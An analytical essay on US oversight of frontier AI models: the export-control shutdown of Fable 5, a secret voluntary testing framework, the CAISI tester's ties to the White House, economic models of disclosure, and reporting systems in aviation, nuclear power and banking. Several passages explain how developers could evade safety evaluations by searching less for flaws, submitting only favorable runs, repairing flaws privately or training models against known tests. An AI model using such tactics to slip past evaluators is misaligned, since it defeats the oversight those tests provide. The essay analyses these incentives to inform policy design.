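The rules can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. This is how the directive could cover Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the flaw.

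Legal writers disagree about whether the export rules cover ordinary users. A model's weights are clearly technology, but a user of Fable 5 never receives them, and only sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology, because the Commerce Department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote use.

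The government could reply that access to a model may in time give away the technology itself, because users can put a huge number of questions to the model and train a rival on its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. An expert can laboriously work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rules exclude finished programs. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model count as access to controlled technology.

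Rozenshtein was more willing to accept the directive and called its legal basis "facially plausible". He suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, which targeted the two models and did not mention particular outputs. Commerce had also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. The Harvard essay's more skeptical reading deserves more weight because it could take the letter's wording into account.

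Anthropic complied with the directive the evening it was issued and got its models back by negotiating. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, and the controls ended a week later. The government can use a legally doubtful power effectively when the target cannot wait for a court to rule.

Ball and Frazier asked whether a president could make a developer hand over a model for vetting. The directive in the Fable case did not do that, so the case does not quite refute them. It restricted who could use a model that the government had already helped to test. But a government with that power can agree not to restrict a model in return for cooperation, and Anthropic's commitments of June 30 were part of such an exchange. Ball and Frazier may well be right about the statutes, but their practical conclusion that the labs' participation would remain voluntary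 looks much weaker.

Export controls are still a clumsy substitute for release approval. They restrict foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify nationality might keep a model running for American citizens and permanent residents. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that use frontier models to review which of their staff had access and from where. The government also cannot recall a model by sending its developer a letter once other people have downloaded the weights.

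### Secret rules and public promises

The White House finalized its testing framework on August 3 but has not published it, and officials did not disclose the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework concerns models' hacking abilities. Ten days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a report that officials were preparing to include models with published weights.

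The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But at the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Benchmarks can justifiably be kept secret because developers might prepare for a known test, but that hardly justifies hiding the rules on what happens to a company that declines to take part. Without seeing those rules, outsiders can't check the government's claim that the system is voluntary.

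The September request to keep new models from UK AISI shows that officials could still influence developers after June without a legal order. Developers were free to refuse, but Anthropic had already promised to cooperate on future models with a department that could reimpose its controls. The request also made American review a condition for British testing, which the June order had not mentioned. When Washington reversed the request in October, The Straits Times said the change gave developers greater latitude to work with Britain. That latitude depends on what officials currently prefer, as the earlier restriction did.

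On September 29, between the request and its reversal, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies publicly signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new preferred term for AI. The signatories promised four layers of protection for frontier models: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the accord was "morally binding" and left room for later legislation. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* pointed out that it creates no legal duties. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

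Under the accord, the companies and the auditors they hire do most of the checking. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". A company could have declined to sign without breaking any law, though its absence from the White House table would have been obvious.

Ten days later, on October 9, the president's new AI task force took a firmer tone and said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, and Reuters took the announcement as a sign that this was changing. A duty to report incidents is still much weaker than mandatory release approval, because the developer reports after something has gone wrong.

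### CAISI moves closer to the White House

While these rules were taking shape, the White House was gaining more control over the government's main AI testers. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, which would be well before the Fable shutdown. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) ran the story with a headline about concerns for CAISI's independence. ABC News reported that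 CAISI had also stopped publishing its research.

These changes affect candor because they bring the people who test a model closer to the people who can act against its developer. Cairncross's office helped design the framework and refused to release the documents about it. Under the June order, the NSA director also consults Cairncross on which models to designate as covered. An engineer who mentions an unproven suspicion to a CAISI tester now has to assume it could reach the White House within days.

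There is no public evidence that a CAISI finding has led officials to block a model. In the Fable case, the damaging report came from Amazon, and CAISI's reported view of the safeguards was favorable. A closer connection might have helped Anthropic in June if officials had asked CAISI to assess the Amazon report before they sent the letter. But an institute that reports to political officials and no longer publishes can't easily show that its technical judgments are independent.

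### Does Washington now approve releases?

Several observers think the government already has a licensing system in effect. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described it as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" in a column on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) put "voluntary" in quotation marks when writing about the federal review.

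The description fits some of the evidence. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and Anthropic regained Fable 5 only after satisfying the Commerce Department. But Anthropic did not need anyone's consent to launch Fable 5, and the government stepped in three days after the launch. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any official agreed to either launch beforehand.

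The American system is better described as advisory testing under heavy informal pressure, and the government has proven it can shut a model down after release. A developer may legally decline a test and may launch if officials say nothing, but it can't count on keeping the model available if they later object. The pressure differs between companies. Anthropic has made written commitments, and a department has threatened to act if it breaks them. A developer that has never clashed with the government has more room to refuse.

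Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but argues that the present system may be worse. A formal regulator would have to give public reasons tied to specific risks, and companies could appeal its decisions. In June, the government published no standard for what made Fable 5 too dangerous, and its developer had to negotiate privately for its return.

That uncertainty makes it hard for a developer to know whether candor will help it. Anthropic tested extensively with the government before launch and still faced a shutdown, so a company might conclude that openness has no benefit. But concealment would not have prevented the shutdown either, because the report that prompted it came from another company's researchers.

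## Why might developers say less when release depends on the results?

Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled how much a seller will find out and reveal about a product when bad news could prevent a sale. They did not have AI in mind, but each model sets out the conditions under which a seller stays quiet, and those conditions can be compared with what AI developers and testers do.

### Three ways to say less

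If an authority could block the launch, the developer whose engineers took over a simulated water plant in four of 200 runs might search less for flaws. It could stop after 20 runs or never build the simulation, and then nobody would know about the attack. It might instead search as before but report less, leaving the authority unaware of an attack that the five employees know about. Or it might prepare for the test instead of the risk, by working out which attacks the authority tries and training the model to resist those.

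A flaw that nobody looked for reaches the public unrepaired. If a developer finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it, the developer may well repair it, but no outsider checks the repair, and water utilities and rival developers learn nothing from the flaw. If a developer prepares for the test, it can honestly report good results, but they mean less than they appear to. The authority can't easily tell these cases apart, because in each one it receives few bad results, just as it would from a developer with a safe model.

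### When buyers treat silence as bad news

Economists have one strong reason, called unraveling, to expect candor even without a law. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) credits the idea to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981.

Imagine nine developers whose models have risk scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and customers know this. If nobody discloses, customers assume an average risk of 50, so the developers with scores below 50 gain by disclosing theirs. The average among those still silent is now 70, so the developers at 50 and 60 gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the developer at 90 is silent, and customers can infer its score from that.

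Unraveling stops early if some firms never tested. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a firm with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no result. Customers assume that a silent firm's product carries the average risk of all silent firms' products, so a firm discloses only if its product is safer than that average.

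The share of firms that have tested strongly affects how many of them disclose their results. Suppose risk is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If customers know that half of all firms have tested, they will estimate a silent firm's risk at about 59, and the 41% of tested firms with worse results will keep them private. If nine firms in ten have tested, the estimate rises to about 76, and only 24% of tested firms stay silent.

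AI developers meet some of these conditions. The leading companies are known to test their models for dangerous abilities, so none could plausibly claim to have done no testing. But outsiders don't know which tests a company ran or how many times. A company that says nothing about the water plant attack may have run that test 200 times, 20 times or never. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a firm can prove its results, for example by having a reputable independent body vouch for them. CAISI and UK AISI could vouch for the results of the tests they see.

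The weakest assumption for AI is that people who notice a developer's silence will act on it. In the standard models, buyers bear the risk and pay less for a dangerous product. But a company that buys an AI model to write software may lose nothing if a stranger uses the same model to attack a water plant. Officials have more reason to care, and an approving authority can withhold consent until it sees a particular result. Approval could therefore strengthen unraveling for any test that the authority knows to ask about.

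### How a duty to report can reduce testing

A law that forces companies to share their test results can lead them to test less. Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) finds that a seller will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. When it is mandatory, buyers can believe that a silent seller never tested, because the law would have required it to disclose any results.

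Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that the model treats testing as free. That is nearly true of repeating an automated attack, but far from true of a months-long search by specialists. Polinsky and Shavell give testing a cost and find that a duty to disclose reduces testing, because a firm that tests can no longer hide a bad result and a firm that doesn't test no longer attracts suspicion.

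In their model, either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, so they do not conclude that disclosure should be voluntary. The advantage of the voluntary rule is that more firms test, and those that discover their products are safer than expected tell customers, who buy more. Firms keep bad results hidden. This is a problem for anyone who uses the model to defend voluntary AI testing, since a tester mainly wants to hear about the bad results.

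The model also assumes that a firm sets a price after learning how dangerous its product is, but can't make the product safer. AI developers can often fix the problems they find, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. This gives them a reason to test that doesn't depend on the disclosure rule, so the real drop in testing may be smaller than in the model.

Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that sellers who may keep silent have too much incentive to investigate, and that requiring them to disclose is socially desirable. Without that requirement, part of what they spend on testing only improves their bargaining position. But according to Bar-Gill and Porat, Shavell's model assumes that buyer and seller are equally well informed before anyone investigates. It also concerns a sale between two parties, while a dangerous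 AI model can harm people who never dealt with the developer, so too much safety testing seems unlikely there.

Bar-Gill and Porat change the first of these assumptions. In their example, a homeowner suspects that there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to find out. If the law requires the owner to show a buyer the survey, an owner with strong suspicions may prefer not to commission one, so that the buyer can't tell them from an owner with no particular worries. AI developers often have similar suspicions, because their engineers have watched the model during training and have a fair idea of where it might fail. A duty to report results would therefore most discourage the tests most likely to find problems.

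In their basic model, a duty to disclose is still the better rule. Voluntary disclosure can be better in several extensions, including one in which the seller can spend money on the property before selling it. That extension is the closest to the situation of an AI developer that can repair a model before release, and it lends some support to the argument for leaving disclosure voluntary.

A voluntary disclosure rule needs some protection for people who stay silent. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that disclosure is no longer voluntary if a buyer may ask whether the seller has found anything bad and the law requires a truthful answer. UK AISI's testers have many chances to ask developers such a question at their regular technical meetings.

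These papers compare voluntary disclosure with a duty to disclose, and none of them covers a veto. Their warning therefore applies equally to mandatory testing without a veto if the law requires developers to hand over their own results. Polinsky and Shavell add that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. In practice, it can specify only some tests. They note, for example, that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

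### How an approval standard changes an applicant's research

Approval demands more than a duty to disclose, because the applicant must produce enough good evidence before it can sell the product. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research and a regulator that decides whether to approve the product. Each result raises or lowers their shared estimate of the probability that the product is good. The company profits from approval either way, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

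Suppose the regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 4 from approving a bad one. If it had to decide immediately, it would approve any product with an estimated chance of being good of at least 80%, since at 80% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). But the company pays for the research, so a regulator that can ask for more will wait for a higher estimate, perhaps 90%. The company then expects to spend more before it can sell, so it gives up sooner when early results disappoint. It might abandon the product when the estimate falls to 30% instead of 20%.

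A higher approval standard thus leads companies to test promising products more and doubtful ones less. Carpenter and Ezell cite the same model to claim that approval makes firms test more, which is true of the products that reach the market. Henry and Ottaviani also find that a regulator that can commit to a standard in advance should set a lower one than it would apply if it waited until the decision, because the company then does more research.

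In this model, a company that gives up never launches, so society may lose a good product but the public isn't exposed to a hidden flaw. The model therefore can't show that approval makes companies conceal results. Henry and Ottaviani exclude concealment by assuming that research results are public. They note that the outcome would be the same if the company held its results privately and could prove them, provided the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. For example, a regulator that knows a trial ran for two years will notice if it receives only one year of data.

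Drug regulators come fairly close to meeting that condition. Carpenter and Ezell describe how a drug must be registered before anyone in the United States studies it in people, and how clinics, hospitals and outside statisticians take part in the trials. An AI developer can use its own computers to run 200 attacks on a model without any outsider knowing, so this assumption fits AI worst of all those in these models. A developer that can hide how much testing it did can also choose which results to submit.

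### Preparing for the test

A developer that chooses which results to submit can get a weak model approved. For example, if an authority accepts a developer's own evaluation, and a flawed model passes that evaluation 30% of the time by luck, a developer that runs the evaluation ten times in private has a 97% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). It could then submit only that pass, and every figure in its application would be true.

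People select favorable evidence when approval is at stake. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which some participants played researchers seeking approval and others played evaluators who could grant it. The researchers could use private information to select a favorable sample. They behaved much as the theory predicted and benefited from being able to manipulate the selection, while the evaluators departed significantly from the predictions.

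A developer can also train a model on the kinds of attack that it expects the authority to try. If those attacks resemble what criminals would do, the training makes the public safer. But if the tests cover only a small part of the danger, a model might learn to resist 50 known jailbreaks and remain vulnerable to another, and the engineers who worked on those 50 would have had less time to look for it.

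A fixed pass mark gives developers a further reason to say less. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company stops research as soon as it has enough evidence for approval, because it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Likewise, an AI developer that has reached the authority's threshold would gain nothing from further tests that might reveal a flaw. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a social planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass.

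UK AISI partly guards against such preparation by keeping some of its methods secret from developers. But this secrecy can't make developers search harder or report more. Both depend on what developers stand to gain and lose.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a developer is deciding whether to search a new model for one serious flaw. The search costs c = 5 (say, $5 million). The chance that the model has the flaw is p = 0.2, and if it does, the search has a d = 0.5 chance of finding it. A repair costs f = 20. If the developer ships the model with the flaw, it expects to lose L = 100 in lawsuits and lost business.

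Three more quantities describe the rules. D is the cost of the delay that follows when the authority learns of a flaw. The chance that the government finds the flaw by itself is q, and K is the penalty if it finds one that the developer had not reported. Assume for now that the developer reports everything it finds. Its gain from searching is then:

p·d·[q(f + D + K) + (1 − q)L − (f + D)] − c

The first two terms in the brackets show the cost of the flaw to a developer that did not search. If the government finds the flaw, the developer pays for the repair, the delay and the penalty; if nobody finds it, the developer loses L. The last term shows the cost to a developer that found and reported the flaw. The difference between these costs matters only when there is a flaw that the search would have caught, which has a 10% chance of happening (0.2 × 0.5).

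| Rules | D | q | K | Gain from searching | Does the developer search? | Chance that the model ships with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory testing, no independent detection | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | Yes | 10% |
| Approval, no independent test | 50 | 0 | 0 | −2 | No | 20% |
| Approval with an independent test | 50 | 0.6 | 0 | −3.8 | No | 8% |
| Approval with an independent test and a penalty | 50 | 0.6 | 80 | +1 | Yes | 4% |

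Approval without independent testing does the most harm. The developer stops searching for flaws, the authority has no other source of information, and twice as many flawed models reach the public as under advisory testing. The developer would still search if it lost no more than 30 to delay when it reported a flaw, or if it expected to lose at least 120 from shipping one. A quick review or strong liability could therefore keep the developer searching without government testing.

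If the government runs an independent test with no penalty, the developer is even less willing to search for flaws, because the government may find them and pay for the testing. Fewer flawed models are still released than under advisory testing, because the government catches 60% of flaws and the developer's own search would have caught only half. So a drop in developers' own testing doesn't reliably show that the public is less safe.

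The veto accounts for only part of that fall. If an equally good outside tester worked under advisory rules, with no delay and no penalty, the gain from searching would be −1.8, so the developer would already have stopped searching. Delay would only lower the gain further, to −3.8. Critics of approval who compare it with a world without capable outside testers will blame the veto for an effect that good advisory testing can also have.

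A penalty restores the incentive to search once K reaches about 63. At K = 80, the developer and the government both search, and only 4% of models ship with the flaw, assuming the government is as likely to find a flaw the developer missed as any other. But the penalty has to apply to any serious flaw the developer failed to report, even one it never looked for. If the penalty applied only to deliberate concealment, a developer that had not searched could plead ignorance, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's paradox, and owe nothing, so the gain from searching would remain at −3.8.

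### When the developer repairs in private

A real developer could also find the flaw, repair it and tell nobody, reducing its loss from 70 to 20. Under approval with no independent test, searching is then worth +3 again, as it is under advisory testing. The developer therefore searches, and the chance of shipping the flaw returns to 10%, but the approval rule now discourages it from reporting the flaw rather than from searching for it.

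Independent testing does not restore the incentive to report a flaw, because a tester who examines the finished model can't find a flaw the developer has already repaired. With an independent test and K = 80, searching and repairing in private is worth +6 to the developer, while searching and reporting is worth +1. The difference is 5 for any values of q and K, because it equals the 10% chance of finding a flaw times the 50 lost to delay.

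Private repair is better for the public than if the developer had never searched, and for a simple fault it may be nearly as good as full disclosure. It is much worse when the repair is incomplete. The developer might patch a single jailbreak, whereas Anthropic chose to redesign its safeguards, and no outside tester would notice. Private repair also doesn't help when the problem has no easy fix, as with a general ability to break into networks. A developer that finds such an ability must report it, hold the model back or release the model without disclosing what it found.

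Developers can face delays even without a statute that imposes them. Under the American mix of advisory testing and informal pressure, a developer that reports a flaw may expect a phone call asking it to wait. If it sees a 40% chance of a delay that would cost it 50, then D is effectively 20, and it has a reason to repair the flaw in private even though no one can formally block the release.

To change that choice, an authority has to examine the developer's conduct as well as its model, so it would need test logs, internal messages or an employee willing to talk. Polinsky and Shavell note that a government, unlike private certifiers, can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal penalties. Even so, the penalty for hiding a repair may have to be large. Reporting costs the developer an extra 50 in the example, so if the authority has a 10% chance of discovering a private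 repair, the penalty must exceed 500, which is five times what the developer would lose by shipping the flaw.

Repeated dealings with a regulator could also discourage developers from hiding problems. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a drug company has strong reasons to behave well in front of its regulator, because its profits depend on future approvals and a good reputation can make these faster and more likely. A leading AI developer would also return to the same authority with each new model. If officials caught it hiding a flaw, they could review its next several models more slowly, which might deter it more than a fine would.

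A badly designed penalty can reduce disclosure. Dye studied a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if an investigator shows that the seller withheld information. Higher damages lead to less disclosure under a wide range of conditions. The published version, *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), reports the same effect when the chance of being caught rises. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more profitable. The result holds only while the expected damages are smaller than the amount the buyer overpaid. A fine that goes to the government would not compensate buyers, so it should avoid this problem.

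Penalties for hiding bad news may also discourage companies from volunteering good news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds this effect when companies can be sued for not disclosing unfavorable information. It also finds that stricter law can be an efficient way to get more information to investors. An authority mainly interested in a model's flaws could accept hearing less good news in exchange for more bad news.

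Mandatory approval is therefore most likely to make developers say less when the authority has no good tests of its own and learns about flaws only when developers choose to report them. Capable independent testing protects the public even if developers search less for flaws, and a penalty for unreported flaws can make them search again. To get developers to share what they find, the authority must also have a credible chance of discovering concealment, and the penalty must be larger than what they would lose from the delay that reporting would cause.

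## What happened to candor when other industries attached consequences to safety information?

Aviation, nuclear power, banking and pollution control all depend on people reporting problems to bodies that can penalize them, or that work with a regulator that can. Some of these reporting arrangements have run for decades alongside strict licensing, so they provide evidence that the economic models cannot. The arrangements differ mainly in who receives the information and what the recipient may do with it.

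| Arrangement | Who receives the information | What the recipient may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | NASA, which does not regulate pilots | Warn the industry and publish findings without names |
| Airline safety action programs (US) | A committee of the airline, its employees and the aviation regulator | Require retraining, but not punish |
| Danish aviation reporting | The aviation regulator | Analyze reports, but not use them to prosecute the reporter |
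| Nuclear peer review (US) | An industry institute; the regulator's inspectors may read the results | Press the plant's owner to improve |
| Bank examination (US) | The bank's supervisor | Restrict or fine the bank, while keeping most findings secret |
| Environmental self-reporting (US) | The environmental regulator | Impose a reduced penalty |
| Car and aircraft certification (US) | The regulator, partly through the manufacturer's own staff | Refuse approval |

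### Why American pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for sharing such details with other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that the airline had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

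The FAA writes American aviation rules and can suspend a pilot's license. In April 1975 it opened its own hazard-reporting program, which received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) gives a particular reason for pilots' distrust. Many people in aviation had contributed to an earlier FAA study of near collisions and believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data.

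NASA studied human error in flying but had no power to discipline pilots. It took over collecting reports in April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to Billings, who managed the project. The FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity for reporters, and the main aviation organizations, most of which had opposed the first program, agreed to recommend the new one to their members. It is therefore unclear how much of the jump from zero came from having NASA receive the reports.

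NASA deletes names and identifying details from each report, except those about crimes and accidents, which it forwards to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says the agency will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it may still record a finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no other violation in the past five years. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incidents that reveal a lack of competence.

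The original immunity was much broader, because a single report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it, saying it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324. On those figures, immunity blocked about a quarter of potential cases. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. The two sides compromised by keeping anonymity but limiting immunity to the person who filed the report, and only for a first violation. The FAA later relaxed that limit to one violation in five years.

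Reporting grew anyway, from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000 according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Online forms made filing easier, and many airlines forward copies of their employees' reports, so the growth exaggerates any increase in frankness. Still, it counts against the claim made in 1979 that pilots would stop reporting if they lost blanket immunity. They seem to have needed secrecy and some protection from punishment, but not a guarantee that the FAA would never find fault with them.

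### Reports that stay inside the airline

NASA's reports have no names, so nobody can retrain a particular pilot or investigate a particular flight in depth. U.S. airlines began addressing this in 1994 with aviation safety action programs. An employee reports to a committee with one member each from management, the employee group and the FAA. The committee can investigate and require retraining. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency takes no action over violations in reports that the committee accepts. Reports that involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or deliberate falsification get no protection, and employees who fail to complete the retraining lose it.

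The FAA sits on the committee, so this program puts a regulator much closer to the reporter than NASA's does. The arrangement depends on rules about what the FAA may do with the reports. One is Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, which the agency adopted in 2001 to keep voluntarily submitted safety information from public release. The FAA's *Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information as Protected from Public* (2003) applied Part 193 to these reports. Until then, airlines had let the FAA's committee member read reports on their premises but had not let the reports leave. The agency concluded that it would not receive the information unless it could promise to keep it secret. It kept the right to open a separate investigation into an event it learned of from a report, but it could not use the report as evidence.

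By the end of 2008, nearly 170 such programs were running at more than 70 companies. But the pilots' program at Delta had stopped in 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008, as AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) reported. The airlines and unions were arguing over whether an employer could punish a pilot who admitted a mistake. The FAA's restraint did not settle that dispute, because pilots also had reason to fear their employers.

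Courts were another threat. After a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Kentucky in 2006 and 49 people died, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's safety reports. The judge reasoned that Congress could have protected the reports but never had. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, and others campaigning for that protection estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary disclosure programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. What happened in 1979 is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts from campaigners.

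### Reporting to a regulator with limited powers

In August 2001 Denmark made it compulsory to report aviation safety incidents directly to the regulator, but kept the reports confidential and barred prosecution based on them. In the next two years, reports from flight crews rose by more than 75% compared with the older voluntary system, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

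Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of a law that gave them immunity for reporting incidents, up from 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from kinds of incident they had not reported before. GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group, makes a fairer comparison by counting only reports of aircraft coming too close together, which rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Controllers had to report within 72 hours to gain immunity, which did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. The law also made it an offense to leak a report.

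The Danish figures show that a regulator can receive candid reports if the law limits how it may use them. Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so the figures can't show which one led to the candid reports.

In the Netherlands, by contrast, a prosecution appears to have reduced reporting. In 1998 a Delta airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its takeoff when the pilots saw another jet being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Reports from controllers then fell by half, according to an account from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, that Moxon relayed in *Flight International*. Eurocontrol was campaigning for legal protection at the time. Still, this is the most direct evidence in aviation that prosecuting some people can discourage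 their colleagues from reporting, even when the court imposes no penalty.

New Zealand's regulator tried to reassure people by choosing to pass information from safety investigations to its enforcement staff only in cases of recklessness. But the law still let it act against carelessness, and the regulator doubted that it could fully convince the industry while that wording remained. Officials in American AI testing often have similar discretion, so developers have to guess what they will do with a finding.

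### Peer review beside a nuclear licensing authority

American nuclear power is a closer parallel to release approval, because a plant may not operate without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plants' owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO has no legal authority. It evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards stricter than the NRC's minimum, and relied on pressure from other owners to get plants to improve.

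According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the NRC's inspector at each plant had to read INPO's evaluation, compare it with the NRC's own findings and check that the owner had reported every significant problem to the NRC. But the inspector could not take the evaluation away or base regulatory action on it. These limits formed a firewall, a rule that keeps candid findings from those who decide or punish. The firewall was only partial, because an inspector who had read about a fault could look for it independently.

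INPO based its reports on frank comments from plant employees. When an advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for copies, the courts had to consider whether publication would make the reports less useful. The NRC could legally compel plants to hand over such information, as the Department of Justice notes, so the argument was about quality, because an owner forced to submit a report could still make sure it contained little information. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not customarily release them, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

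In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits INPO with a major part in the industry's improvement and calls its method "communitarian regulation". The title refers to the owners' shared fate, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and government against all of them. But peer pressure sometimes needed the regulator's power behind it. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in March 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the owner's top executives soon left.

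Nuclear power therefore shows that confidential criticism can continue even when an authority holds a veto. The candor of that criticism is harder to judge than in aviation because outsiders could not read the reports. The secrecy also left the public less informed. Over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case, several plants had set a type of pressure-relief valve incorrectly, and the owners learned of the problem but the public received no notice. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out. GAO also found that the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work, so private review had partly replaced public oversight.

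### Bank examiners who can also punish

American bank supervision has no comparable separation between gathering information and punishing. Examiners can demand a bank's records, question its staff and, at the largest banks, work on the premises all year. The same agency can then order the bank to change its practices or pay a fine. Supervisors publish formal enforcement orders but keep their ratings and most criticisms secret, largely because bad news could start a run on the bank. Banks cooperate because the law requires it and because they will face the same supervisor next year.

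Bank examinations produce a great deal of information, but a bank can still hide what examiners don't know to ask for. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, an episode known as the London Whale. A Senate investigation reported in 2013 that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to its main supervisor, which had dozens of examiners at the bank, and had not told the agency when the portfolio grew enormously in 2011.

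Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, examiners had found many of its weaknesses, but their superiors were slow to force repairs. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks, so more candor would have helped little. A tester of AI models could likewise learn of a flaw and fail to act, whether or not it had the power to block a release.

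### Lower penalties for companies that confess

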